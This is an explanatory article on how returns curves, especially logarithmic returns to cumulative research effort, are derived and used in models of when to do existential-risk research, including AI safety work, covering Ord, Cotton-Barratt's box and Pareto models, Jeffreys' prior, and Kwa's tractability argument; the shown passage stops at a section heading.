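# Logarithmic returns to cumulative research effort in models of when to work on existential risk

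## What a returns curve is and why timing models need one

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) describes an existential risk as one that threatens the survival or development of humanity. Engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are two common examples. Much of the work on reducing such risks is research, which can be done now or later. Early research may address the wrong problem because the danger is far off and its form unclear, while later research may not be finished in time. Since 2014 a handful of writers have tried to model this trade-off, and their models need a rule that turns the total effort spent on a problem into a chance that somebody solves it in time. The usual rule is logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. This rule is convenient and has a serious argument behind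 it, but there are alternatives, and the choice of rule can change the advice about when to work.

Suppose that AI developers will one day be able to build a system that could seize control of the world if its goals were wrong, and that nobody yet knows how to get the goals right. Somebody has to solve that safety problem before the system exists. The date it first exists is the *deadline*, which nobody knows. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a personal median estimate of 2038 for AI of roughly this kind, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. A planner allocating a hundred researcher-years therefore cannot simply count back from 2038. Work scheduled for 2035 will be too late if the deadline falls in 2030. Work done in 2027 will be ready whichever date turns out to be right, though it may not help much if the deadline is in 2060 and the systems of that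 time look nothing like those of 2027.

### Ord's essay on the timing of labour

The debate goes back to a short essay by Ord (2014), *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Ord asked when a unit of work does the most good, and gave one consideration for waiting and four for starting.

The case for waiting rests on *nearsightedness*. It is hard to foresee what form a distant threat will take, so work done long before the deadline loses some of its relevance. Ord gives the example of someone who spends a decade working to make self-improving AI safer, then learns that AI was not the most critical risk or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time of writing had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

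The considerations on the other side apply mostly to work other than direct research. *Course setting* means finding out whether the whole effort is heading the wrong way and correcting it if so, which helps more the sooner it happens. *Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. *Growth* increases the amount of work that can be done later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord reckoned that an early hour of movement building (persuading other people to join the cause) could well produce a hundred hours later. *Serial depth* is the exception that does concern direct research. Some research has stages that must follow one another, so extra people at the end cannot fully make up for a late start. Ord was least certain of this consideration, and the business examples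 he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that work over the following decade should put more weight on course setting, self-improvement and growth, with most direct research on particular risks coming later. The deadline seemed far off, as the median expert in a survey he cited gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

Ord's essay describes how the value of a unit of work changes with its date, but it says little about how that value changes as other people do more work, and it includes no returns curve. In a note added later, Ord gave a reason this matters, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If the deadline comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem by then, so one more unit of work adds more than it would after decades of work by a growing field. This is a reason to do direct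 research earlier, as a hedge, and Ord wrote that the effect can be large. Its size depends on how fast an extra unit loses value as the total grows, so estimating it requires a returns curve.

### From an unknown difficulty to a curve

The curve came from a series of posts about choosing between research projects, such as nuclear fusion and medicine. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) drew the series together at the end of that year. The first post, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, sets up the model of a single problem that the timing literature later used.

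Let *cumulative effort*, z, be all the relevant work that anybody has done on the problem up to a given date, in researcher-years or in money. Let *difficulty*, D, be the amount of cumulative effort that solves it. In the model nothing short of D achieves anything, and D solves the problem completely. If somebody knew D, the graph of success against effort would be a single step from zero to one. Nobody does know D, so from today's point of view the step could be in many places. Averaging over those places, each weighted by its probability, gives the *returns curve*:

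F(z) = P(D ≤ z)

The returns curve gives the chance, judged today, that z units of effort are enough to solve the problem. The curve can be smooth, with diminishing returns, even when the problem itself has no smooth returns, because the smoothness comes from uncertainty about D, the amount of effort required.

There are two ways to value one more unit of effort, and it is easy to run them together. The *marginal chance*, f(z), is the slope of the returns curve: the extra chance of success, seen from today, from raising the total a little above z. The *hazard*, h(z), is the chance that the next unit solves the problem given that the first z units have already failed:

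h(z) = f(z) / (1 − F(z))

A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a problem will take at most 400 researcher-years, and someone thinks there is a 40% chance that D falls in the first hundred, 30% in the second, 20% in the third and 10% in the fourth.

| Block of 100 researcher-years | Returns curve at end of block | Marginal chance of the block | Hazard of the block | Hazard if there is also a 50% chance that no solution exists |
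|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Second | 70% | 30% | 50% | 19% |
| Third | 90% | 20% | 67% | 15% |
| Fourth | 100% | 10% | 100% | 9% |

Before any work begins, the third block has a 20% chance of bringing success. A team that has finished two blocks without success can rule out the 70% of possibilities in which D was below 200. Two thirds of the remaining 30% lie in the third block, so the team now has a two-thirds chance of succeeding in that block. The marginal chance therefore falls from block to block, while the hazard rises to 100%.

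The last column changes one belief by adding an even chance that no amount of effort would solve the problem. The other probabilities halve, so every marginal chance also halves, but the shape of the marginal-chance column stays the same. The hazard now falls instead, because each failure is partly evidence that the problem has no solution. In the comments under the post, Cotton-Barratt granted that the basic model assumes a solution exists, and advised multiplying the value of the work by the probability that one does. That works for decisions made today, but calculating the hazard after a run of failures also requires lowering that probability.

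### Which quantity a timing model uses

A planner looking ahead to a deadline needs to know how much a little extra work would raise the chance of success. Extra work makes a difference only if D lies just above the total that everybody else will have put in by then. The planner therefore needs the slope of the curve at that total, and the total depends on when the deadline comes.

The beliefs in the table show how this affects timing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the deadline comes early, when the field has spent 100 researcher-years, and an 80% chance that it comes late, after 300. A donor can pay for one extra block of 100 now or save the money for later. Work done now counts in full if the deadline is early, but nearsightedness halves its relevance if the deadline is late. Work done later counts in full if the deadline is late and not at all if it is early. If D is equally likely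 to fall anywhere within a given block, half a block of relevant work adds half the chance that a full block would. An extra block adds 30 percentage points in the early case and 10 in the late case. Working now is therefore worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points and waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the donor should pay now.

Now suppose the curve changes while the dates, their odds and the loss of relevance stay the same. Each of the four blocks has a 25% chance of containing D, so returns do not diminish. Working now is worth 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 15 points and waiting is worth 0.8 × 25 = 20, so the donor should wait.

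Economists had most of this apparatus forty years earlier, though they built their models around the hazard. Kamien and Schwartz (1974), in *Risky R & D with Rivalry*, studied a firm that does not know how much cumulative effort an invention will take or when a rival will get there first. The rival's arrival acts as a deadline. The hazard suits this problem because a firm stops paying once it succeeds, so it spends more only if earlier spending has failed. Kamien and Schwartz proved that planned spending rises over time if the hazard never falls as work accumulates. They warned that this result might not hold if the firm grew more pessimistic with each setback. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, studied such cases, which they also described in terms of unknown difficulty, and found that a firm facing a falling hazard may slow down for a while or give up.

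The model in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann 2025) is closer to the safety case because it has a team and a fixed deadline. Past effort encourages the team when the hazard is rising and discourages it when the hazard is falling. In both cases, effort rises just before the deadline. This rise depends on the assumption that work is more burdensome when crammed into a short time. The team therefore does best to spread its effort evenly over the time left, so its rate of effort rises as that time shrinks without success.

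### What the single step leaves out

The all-or-nothing step at D is crude. It fits one-off questions best, where somebody has to find an answer once and then everybody has it. Cotton-Barratt contrasted these with jobs like giving a laptop to every child, which are large but repeat a known task, so a planner can estimate their cost fairly well. A planner can't do this for a one-off question, and the step is useful here because it puts all the uncertainty into one number, D, about which people can at least state beliefs.

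Cotton-Barratt noted that the simplification ignores differences in the quality of resources and in researchers' luck, but judged that neither would change expectations by much. The post includes no calculation to support this. The judgement looks right for luck, since D can stand for the amount of effort that turns out to be enough, whether researchers are lucky or not.

The model also leaves out partial success, which is harder to account for than some other omissions. A half-finished safety method might remove some of the risk, but in the model it removes none. Cotton-Barratt conceded in the comments that success or failure is not always a good description. One fix is to read F(z) as the expected share of the risk that z units of effort remove. But F is then no longer a probability distribution for D, so arguments based on our ignorance of D no longer apply to it directly.

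Cumulative effort also ignores how work is spread across people and time. A thousand people working for a month and eight people working for a decade contribute about the same number of researcher-years, but if Ord is right about serial depth, they will not make equal progress. Kamien and Schwartz addressed this by separating money from effort, so that faster spending buys less effort per dollar, but most of the existential-risk models do not make this distinction.

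Grossman and Shapiro also considered a project whose length is known but whose rate of advance is random. A team on such a project can see how far it has come, but a curve drawn against effort alone leaves out that information. Cotton-Barratt made a similar observation about fusion. Anyone can tell that spending another $100 today will not finish the job today, whatever the curve implies.

The most awkward omission is the choice of approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can think up new approaches at a cost, without knowing which are valid. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one succeeds at a random moment, sooner on average if the problem is easy. Failure could therefore mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard, and the best policy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to ones dropped earlier. The chance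 of success then does not depend on z alone. If each approach has a 30% chance of being valid, a field that puts all its effort into one has at most a 30% chance of success, while ten approaches with enough effort behind each would bring the chance close to 97%. A returns curve therefore assumes some way of dividing effort among approaches.

### The rival curves

People who accept the step at D can still disagree about where D is likely to be, and that is the main dispute. It matters for timing because, as Cotton-Barratt (2015) warned in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the paper's conclusions.

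The logarithmic view rests on a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to each order of magnitude of difficulty within some range. Every doubling of cumulative effort z then adds the same chance of success, so the marginal chance falls as 1/z. On a second view, the marginal chance also declines steadily, but as z to the power −η, where the *curvature* η may be above one (faster than logarithmic) or below it (slower). On a third view, the first stretch of work adds almost nothing, and the curve either has a threshold far from the origin or is S-shaped (flat at first, then steep, then flat again).

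## The case for logarithmic returns from ignorance about difficulty

Ignorance about the difficulty D may be enough to determine the rough shape of the returns curve. Cotton-Barratt argued this in 2014 for problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture, or writing down a concrete description of human values. Nobody can estimate the difficulty of such problems even to the nearest power of ten. Splitting them into parts helps little, because one part may account for nearly all the difficulty, in which case quick progress on the others reveals little about the total.

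Cotton-Barratt gave a test for this kind of ignorance. A person counts as ignorant if, for every difficulty X, they put a probability of at most about 30% on D lying between X and 10X. The 30% is a rough figure, and lowering it makes the test stricter.

To pass the test, a person has to spread their belief evenly across the powers of ten. Suppose D could be anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. Someone who treats every number in that range as equally likely isn't neutral about the problem's difficulty. They are 90% sure that it is very hard, because 90% of the numbers lie above 10,000.

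The argument also needs a second premise, that belief is smooth, because passing the 30% test does not guarantee logarithmic returns. Someone could put 25% on each of 20, 700, 20,000 and 700,000 researcher-years and pass easily, but their returns curve would have four sudden jumps with flat stretches between them. Cotton-Barratt argues that people this unsure of the order of magnitude have no grounds for favouring particular values. Their belief, drawn on a log scale, should therefore form a smooth curve, probably with a single hump unless they have several distinct ideas about how somebody will solve the problem. The 30% test rules out a narrow hump, and a wide, smooth one is close to flat over any short stretch, so each doubling of effort within that stretch covers about the same amount of probability.

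A bell curve on the log scale that only just passes the test has a standard deviation of 1.3 powers of ten, and it is roughly flat near the middle. Near the median difficulty, a doubling of effort adds about 9 percentage points to the chance of success. At totals twenty times smaller or larger than the median, it adds between 5 and 6 points. The gain from a doubling therefore varies by less than a factor of two across that 400-fold range. This fits Cotton-Barratt's remark that the flat approximation to an example curve was never off by much more than a factor of two in the middle. The approximation is poor further out, and at 400 times the median a doubling adds little more than 1 point.

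### The box model

A flat belief has to stop somewhere, so the box model cuts it off at x, the least effort that could plausibly solve the problem, and at y, the most it could plausibly need. On a scale of natural logarithms the box runs from ln x to ln y, so its width is ln(y/x). The total probability is 1, so its height is 1/ln(y/x). Spending z units of effort covers the stretch from ln x to ln z, and the chance of success is the share of the box covered:

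F(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The slope of ln z is 1/z, so the marginal chance is

f(z) = 1 / (z ln(y/x))

Now suppose that the field has spent z units and failed, and would have recognised a success. Then D must be greater than z. What remains of the box runs from ln z to ln y, and its height has to rise to 1/ln(y/z) to bring the total back to 1. The hazard is therefore

h(z) = 1 / (z ln(y/z))

Dividing f(z) by 1 − F(z) gives the same answer.

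Suppose x is 10 researcher-years and y is 100,000. Each of the four orders of magnitude between them then has 25% of the probability, which passes the test. The width of the box is ln 10,000, or about 9.21.

| Cumulative effort (researcher-years) | Returns curve | Marginal chance of one more researcher-year | Hazard of one more researcher-year | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, given failure so far |
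|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.11% | 0.14% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.011% | 0.022% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 0.0011% | 0.0043% | 30% |

Seen from the start, every doubling inside the box adds 7.5 percentage points. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years adds as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, though the second step takes a hundred times as much work. One researcher-year is therefore worth a hundred times as much to a field that will have done 100 by the deadline as to one that will have done 10,000. The box model quantifies this effect, which underlies Ord's later note about early deadlines.

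The hazard column falls more slowly than the marginal chance. It falls until cumulative effort reaches y/e, about 37,000 researcher-years here, and then rises. Over most of its range, then, a log-uniform problem is a falling-hazard project of the kind Grossman and Shapiro studied. The last column rises throughout and reaches certainty at 50,000, because the box model excludes any difficulty above 100,000.

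The model also corrects a common way of overrating one's own contribution. Suppose the world will spend 1,000 researcher-years on a problem, a donor could raise that to 2,000, and the donor's best guess is that the problem needs 1,500. A donor who treats that guess as fact will conclude that the whole value of a solution depends on the gift. Under the assumptions in the box above, the gift adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of a solution. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) derives the general formula, in which raising the total from z₀ to z₁ adds ln(z₁/z₀)/ln(y/x) to that chance, so the gain shrinks as the range of plausible difficulty widens. The post recommends "moderate fatalism" about all-or-nothing problems, meaning that contributors should expect not to make the difference but may still have good reason to contribute.

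### Why the scale should be logarithmic

Statisticians faced another form of this question decades earlier, when they asked how to express a belief about a positive quantity before having any evidence of its size. In *Theory of Probability* (1939), the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed giving equal probability to equal intervals of the quantity's logarithm.

One of his reasons was that ignorance about a quantity is also ignorance about its powers. Density and specific volume are reciprocals, so a person who knows nothing about one knows nothing about the other, yet a flat belief about density is far from flat about specific volume. Similarly, a planner can describe research difficulty as the number of researcher-years a solution takes, D, or as the fraction of a solution that one researcher-year provides, 1/D. If D lies between 10 and 100,000, a flat belief about D puts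 90% of the probability between 10,000 and 100,000, while a flat belief about 1/D puts 90% between 10 and 100. A log-uniform belief gives each of the four powers of ten 25% under either description.

Jeffreys also argued by elimination. Someone with no reference value in mind must use a density that is a power of the quantity, since any other function of a length or a duration would need a reference length or duration. If the power is greater than −1, the weight above any chosen value is infinite and the weight below it is finite, which amounts to being sure that the quantity exceeds any number one can name. If the power is less than −1, the reverse holds, which amounts to being sure that the quantity is smaller than any positive number one can name. Only a density proportional to 1/D, the log-uniform prior, avoids both kinds of unwarranted certainty.

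Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, reached the same rule from a principle of consistency, that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. His example has two observers whose watches run at different rates and who both want to estimate the rate of a random process. For research, let one planner count difficulty in researcher-years and another in a unit a times smaller, so that the second planner's figure for any problem is a times larger. If neither has any idea of the scale of the problem, they are in the same state of knowledge and should use the same function f for their beliefs. They are also describing the same problem, so converting the units of one belief must give the other. Both conditions hold for every a only if

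f(D) = a f(aD)

and the solution is a constant divided by D.

Jaynes restricted the rule to those positive quantities for which a change of scale leaves the problem looking the same. No practical problem looks the same after a change from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy, so the argument holds only within the range that a person's ignorance covers. Research has familiar scales as well. A career lasts about forty years, and a planner may know quite well that a question is too hard for one doctoral thesis. Such knowledge limits the argument to a middle range of difficulties, which is roughly where the box model uses it.

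A larger gap separates the statistical argument from its use in timing models. Jeffreys offered his rule as an impersonal starting point that evidence would then correct, and wrote that it implied nothing about how often such quantities fall in different ranges. With repeated measurements, the starting point soon stops mattering. But a one-off research problem yields hardly any evidence about D before somebody solves it, beyond the fact that z units were too few. A timing model's results therefore depend almost entirely on the prior, and the planner is using it as a claim about how often difficulties fall in different ranges, which Jeffreys said it was not. The symmetry arguments make a log-uniform prior a reasonable way to express ignorance, but whether real problems have difficulties spread like this is an empirical question.

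Benford's law, which Cotton-Barratt mentioned, is weak support for a log-uniform belief about difficulty. The law is that in many collections of numbers, about 30% of the entries begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. A log-uniform belief over whole powers of ten reproduces these shares, because on a log scale the numbers from 100 to 200 take up 30% of the distance from 100 to 1,000, and the numbers from 900 to 1,000 take up less than 5%. But any broad and smooth belief satisfies the law, because it depends only on where numbers fall within a power of ten, added up over all the powers. The bell curve described earlier fits it almost perfectly, even though a doubling is worth seven times more at the median than at 400 times the median.

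### Cut-offs, insoluble problems and bad approaches

A log-uniform prior over all positive numbers is not a probability distribution, because its total weight is infinite. Jeffreys accepted this and used infinity, rather than 1, to represent certainty. A critic objected that the probability of finding the quantity between any two given values was then zero. Jeffreys replied that if one really knew nothing about a quantity, finding it in an arbitrary finite range would be a remarkable coincidence. That may satisfy a statistician who is about to collect data, but a planner cannot use a returns curve that stays at zero for every finite amount of effort. Cotton-Barratt avoided the problem by treating the box as an approximation for use in the middle of the range, since belief cannot be flat everywhere.

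The drawback is that someone has to choose the cut-offs, x and y. Jeffreys thought cutting off the ends of his prior would change very little, but he was considering cases where the data fell well inside the limits. In the box model, the cut-offs set the height of the box, so they affect every absolute figure. In the worked case, raising y from 100,000 to 10 million researcher-years lowers the gain from each doubling from 7.5 to 5.0 percentage points.

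Comparisons between dates depend much less on the cut-offs. With either value of y, an extra researcher-year is worth ten times more at a total of 100 than at a total of 1,000, because ln(y/x) cancels from the ratio. The cut-offs therefore hardly affect the choice of when to work on the problem, though they matter a good deal to the choice between this problem and a different one. This changes if one of the totals lies outside the range from x to y. If no amount of effort below 1,000 researcher-years could solve the problem, and an early deadline would arrive after only 500, one more researcher-year before that deadline adds nothing. The logarithmic rule can therefore fail at either end of the range when the bounds on difficulty are known.

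Some problems can't be solved with any amount of effort, and the box doesn't allow for them. Including that possibility scales down every marginal chance equally, so comparisons between dates stay the same, but it has a large effect on the hazard. In the worked case, if the probability that a solution exists starts at 50%, it falls to 43% after 100 fruitless researcher-years, 33% after 1,000 and 20% after 10,000. The chance that the next doubling succeeds then rises only from 4% to 6% over that whole range, compared with 7.5% to 30% in the original box. The growing confidence in the last column of the table came from assuming that the problem must be solved before 100,000 researcher-years.

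Wu raises a different doubt, which is that work may fail because the approach is flawed, not because the problem is hard. The box model excludes this possibility, so any z units of failed effort rule out every difficulty up to z. In one of Wu's examples, the problem has a 50% chance of being hard, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast if the problem is easy. Wu's formula implies that a solver who works on a single approach should raise the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 60% after about one unit of failed effort, then lower it to 51% after four. By then the solver is nearly sure that the approach is flawed, and work on a flawed approach gives no information about the problem's difficulty.

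A field that has spent 1,000 researcher-years on one idea has therefore learned much less about D than the box model implies. In response, Wu's solver works on the first approach up to some limit, then on a second up to the same limit, then on both together up to a slightly higher limit before starting a third. If even hard problems are solvable, the solver never stops adding approaches. While the second approach is failing, the solver's confidence in the first rises, because a hard problem would explain why neither has worked yet.

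Wu's results also suggest a partial defence of logarithmic returns. In a version of the model with very many small approaches, a solver who knows the difficulty and opens new approaches at the best rate faces a constant hazard. The effort required then depends on luck, but nine times out of ten it falls between a twentieth of the average and three times the average. If nobody knows that average to within four powers of ten, this variation only blurs the belief about D, and a flat belief stays flat when blurred, except near the ends. Returns can therefore stay logarithmic despite bad approaches if a field keeps trying new ones, but they will level off much sooner if it stays with one idea.

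### What a unit of research is worth

Cotton-Barratt's main use for the box model was to compare research problems with each other. Start with a single funder who has spent z on a problem without success, and let B be the benefit of having the solution one year sooner. An extra dollar now has a chance k/z of bringing the solution this year instead of next, so it is worth

kB/z

and in the box model k = p/ln(y/z), where p is the chance of a solution by the time the total reaches y. The alternative is to keep the dollar for a year and earn interest at rate i. Spending now is better until z reaches kB/i. Cotton-Barratt took interest of 3% and a k of 1/15, which corresponds roughly to even odds of success within a thousand times the effort so far, and found that total spending should reach about twice the yearly benefit.

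The three parts of kB/z match an informal checklist that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours were already using to choose between causes. B is the scale of the problem, 1/z is its neglectedness and k is its tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the checklist, and took the match as some evidence that the checklist is robust. Tractability had been the vaguest of the three, and identifying it with k makes it a number.

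Tractability splits into the likelihood that a solution exists, the width of the remaining range of difficulty, ln(y/z), and an adjustment for whether the field has entered the box. A perpetual motion machine fails on the first, and travel to other stars fails on the last, since nobody could do it soon. For problems that pass both, only ln(y/z) is left, and the logarithm compresses large disagreements. If one person thinks a problem may need a million times the effort so far and another thinks it may need ten times, their estimates of y differ by a factor of 100,000, but their estimates of k differ by a factor of only six.

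The calculation changes when other people are funding the work too. Suppose their annual spending is R now and grows at a steady rate g, whatever the extra donor does. Cumulative effort then also grows at rate g, and in the box model equal proportional growth brings equal chances, so the chance of a solution is the same every year, about pg/ln(y/z). If the solution would have come in a given year, an extra dollar today brings it forward by one dollar's share of that year's spending, and the benefit is B divided by that spending. Adding up the years, with B constant in present value, makes g cancel out:

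value of an extra dollar ≈ pB / (R ln(y/z))

For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt put in $5 billion a year for R, $1,000 billion a year for B, and a 50% chance of success within 100 times the effort so far. The result is about $22 of benefit per dollar. According to a companion post, *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, Cotton-Barratt found $1.5 billion of current spending in a quick search and raised the figure to allow for inputs other than money. The benefit was a guess at a bit over 1% of the world economy.

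The guess about difficulty matters least here. If even odds of success required 10,000 times the effort so far instead of 100 times, the result would fall from $22 to $11, whereas a tenfold error in B or R would change it tenfold. An example in the comments, on anti-ageing medicine, shows how far the other inputs can move an answer. The commenter assumed $1 billion a year of relevant research, 250 million healthy years of life gained annually, and a 20% chance of success within 300 times the historical effort, which gives a cost of about $115 per healthy year. The commenter had been torn between 10 and 10,000 times the historical effort, but choosing 10,000 would have raised the cost only to about $185. The same commenter recalled that an earlier estimate, made for a conference talk in a more optimistic mood, was roughly a hundred times better.

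These formulas give the value of starting a stream of yearly benefits sooner. But a solution to an existential risk has to arrive before a deadline, and arriving a year earlier than necessary may add nothing. The planner should then multiply the value of preventing the catastrophe by how much an extra unit of work raises the chance of a solution by the deadline, which still falls as 1/z.

### Whether tractability varies only a hundredfold

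Because the logarithm shrinks disagreements, Kwa (2022) argued in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* that the 80,000 Hours scoring system let tractability vary too widely for the problems people spend time analysing. The system allowed tractability to vary over four powers of ten, compared with eight for scale and six for neglectedness. Kwa defined tractability as the expected share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve.

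The argument assumes that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable, and worthwhile problems that easy are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thought that most solvable problems were more tractable than that, and gave as examples a Mars colony and the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved. Most problems should therefore be within a factor of ten of the typical one in tractability, a hundredfold range in all. If someone believes that one cause is 300 times larger than another, tractability will seldom make up for the difference.

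A commenter asked whether this assumed its own conclusion. Kwa answered that the argument rested on a different assumption, that tractability changes little as a problem becomes less neglected, and that the conclusion followed from it. This is only half right, because logarithmic returns mean that each doubling of effort on one problem is worth the same. They don't limit how much that value differs between problems, each of which can have its own k. Another commenter gave the example of two equally important and equally cost-effective causes, one of which has a thousandth of the other's resources. Their tractability must differ a thousandfold, whatever the shape of their returns.

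The lower limit of the range comes from Kwa's judgement that a thousandfold increase in effort would give most soluble problems at least a 10% chance of being solved. In the box model, if a solution certainly exists and the field is already inside the box, a doubling of effort adds as little as 1 percentage point to the chance of success only if y is about 10³⁰ times the effort so far. No research problem has a plausible range of difficulty that wide, so the lower limit holds for problems of this kind. The limit no longer holds when it is uncertain whether a solution exists. A problem with a one in a thousand chance of being soluble, but otherwise like the worked case, gains less than a hundredth of a percentage point from each doubling, though its returns are still logarithmic.

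Kwa allowed for this by excluding problems that may be impossible in theory, that nobody has a plan for attacking, or whose returns are far from logarithmic. It can be hard to tell when a problem belongs in that group, as an exchange in the comments shows. Kwa suggested that a school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty should still put the chance of solving it in the next 100 above 1%, unless there are strong signs that it is very hard. Another commenter replied that a student who has tried every method they know, and has no way to learn new ones, could reasonably go below 1%. Kwa later went back and forth on whether real researchers are more like that student or one who can still learn new methods by reading, but thought that a whole academic field working on AI alignment was less likely to get stuck than a student working alone.

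## The case for faster or slower diminishing returns

Returns are logarithmic only where belief about difficulty is flat on a log scale. If someone thinks a problem is more likely, or less likely, to need 10,000 researcher-years than 1,000, their belief isn't flat. Their returns may still diminish smoothly, but at a different rate, which the curvature η measures. If f(z) is proportional to z^(−η), doubling cumulative effort divides the marginal chance by 2^η. After a doubling, one more researcher-year is worth 71% as much as before if η = ½, 50% if η = 1, and 25% if η = 2.

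On many curves the rate of decline changes along the way, so η has its own value at each total:

η = − d ln f / d ln z

This is roughly the percentage by which the marginal chance falls when cumulative effort rises by 1%.

### How belief about difficulty sets the curvature

Let g be the density of difficulty on a log scale, meaning the probability per unit of ln z. Raising effort by a small fraction ε takes εz researcher-years and covers a stretch of length ε on the log scale. The probability in that stretch is f(z) × εz by one reckoning and g × ε by the other, so f(z) = g/z. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

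η = 1 − d ln g / d ln z

The 1 comes from the logarithmic scale, on which a researcher-year covers a tenth as much distance at a total of 1,000 researcher-years as at a total of 100. The second term depends on whether g rises or falls as difficulty increases. Where g is flat, η is exactly 1. Returns diminish more slowly than this below the peak of g and faster above it. Two people with the same belief about a problem's difficulty can therefore use different values of η if one is planning for a small field and the other for a large one.

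The simplest curve with η below 1 is a power law, F(z) = (z/y)^β, where y is the greatest possible difficulty and β lies between 0 and 1. Its curvature η is 1 − β everywhere. With β = ½ and y = 10,000 researcher-years, the chance of success is 10% after 100 researcher-years, 50% after 2,500 and 100% after 10,000. Doubling effort from 100 to 200 researcher-years adds 4 percentage points, and doubling it from 2,500 to 5,000 adds 21. This curve suits someone who suspects the problem is hard, since it puts 68% of the probability above 1,000 researcher-years.

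A log-normal belief, which is a bell curve on the log scale, has no single curvature. If μ is the logarithm of the median difficulty and σ is the standard deviation, both in natural logarithms, the rule gives

η = 1 + (ln z − μ)/σ²

The curvature is 1 at the median and rises steadily with ln z, at a rate that depends on σ². The table compares a wide belief with a narrow one. The wide belief has a standard deviation of 1.3 powers of ten and only just passes Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance, while the narrow belief has a standard deviation of a factor of two.

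| Cumulative effort, relative to the median difficulty | η, wide belief (σ = 3.0) | η, narrow belief (σ = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.74 | −3.8 |
| Half | 0.92 | −0.4 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| Twice | 1.08 | 2.4 |
| Ten times | 1.26 | 5.8 |

For the wide belief, the logarithmic rule is a decent approximation over the whole table. But the marginal chance falls about 330-fold between the median and a hundred times the median, compared with 100-fold under the logarithmic rule.

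For the narrow belief, the rule is useless almost everywhere. The marginal chance falls about 2,500-fold between the median and ten times the median. The negative values at the top of the column mean that the marginal chance is still rising, so returns are increasing. This happens at any total below e^(−σ²) times the median, which is about 60% of the median for the narrow belief and less than 1/7,000 of it for the wide one. A person who can estimate a problem's difficulty to within about a factor of two should not use the logarithmic rule, even though their curve is just as smooth.

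### The Pareto model

Cotton-Barratt's 2014 post on problems of unknown difficulty began with a different model and only then turned to the box. The prior there is a power law, which keeps its shape in any units. After z₀ units of failed effort, what remains of that prior is a Pareto distribution:

P(D > z) = (z₀/z)^α

The shape parameter α sets how thick the tail is. The hazard is α/z, which Cotton-Barratt compared with the box model's hazard, 1/(z ln(y/z)). Both are 1/z multiplied by a term for the problem's difficulty, and he judged them broadly consistent.

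Returns in the Pareto model are in line with logarithmic returns for the next unit of effort, but not for units added to a much larger future total. For those later units, the planner needs the marginal chance of success as seen from today, which is the hazard multiplied by the chance that the problem is still unsolved at that total. In the box model, the hazard falls a little more slowly than 1/z, but the chance of still being unsolved also falls, so their product falls exactly as 1/z. In the Pareto model, the hazard already falls as 1/z and the chance of still being unsolved falls as z^(−α), so η = 1 + α.

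Suppose a field has spent 100 researcher-years on a problem without success. One planner has a log-uniform belief about the total effort required, with an upper limit of 100,000 researcher-years. A second planner has a Pareto belief with α = 1/ln(1,000), or about 0.145, which gives the same chance of success in the next researcher-year. A third planner has a Pareto belief with α = 1.

| Cumulative effort (researcher-years) | Marginal chance, box | Marginal chance, Pareto with α = 0.145 | Marginal chance, Pareto with α = 1 |
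|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.145% | 0.145% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0145% | 0.0104% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.00145% | 0.00074% | 0.0001% |

The first two planners would pay the same for a researcher-year today, but the second would pay about half as much for one added to a total of 10,000. The matching Pareto distribution puts more probability in the tail, so it gives a 63% chance of success by 100,000 researcher-years, while the box distribution gives certain success. The third planner is the most optimistic about the next year's work but expects the least from adding to a large field, because the problem will probably have been solved long before then.

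Cotton-Barratt found the size of α hard to settle from first principles, and thought the width of a box was easier to introspect. But α can be put in similar terms, because the even-odds point is 2^(1/α) times the effort so far, which is twice that effort if α = 1, four times if α = ½, and about 120 times if α = 0.145. The test of ignorance also limits α. A Pareto belief puts a probability of 1 − 10^(−α) on the first power of ten above z₀, and keeping this below 30% requires α to be at most 0.155. The same calculation for the power-law curve limits β to 0.155. Anyone who passes the test and has constant curvature must therefore have η between about 0.85 and 1.15. This is good support for the logarithmic rule as an approximation, though over a hundredfold rise in effort, even a curvature of 1.15 halves the value of an extra unit relative to that rule.

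Cotton-Barratt's alternative was to estimate α from a very broad class of solved problems. This would tend to overestimate α, because it leaves out problems that people have tried and failed to solve.

### Unknown rates of success

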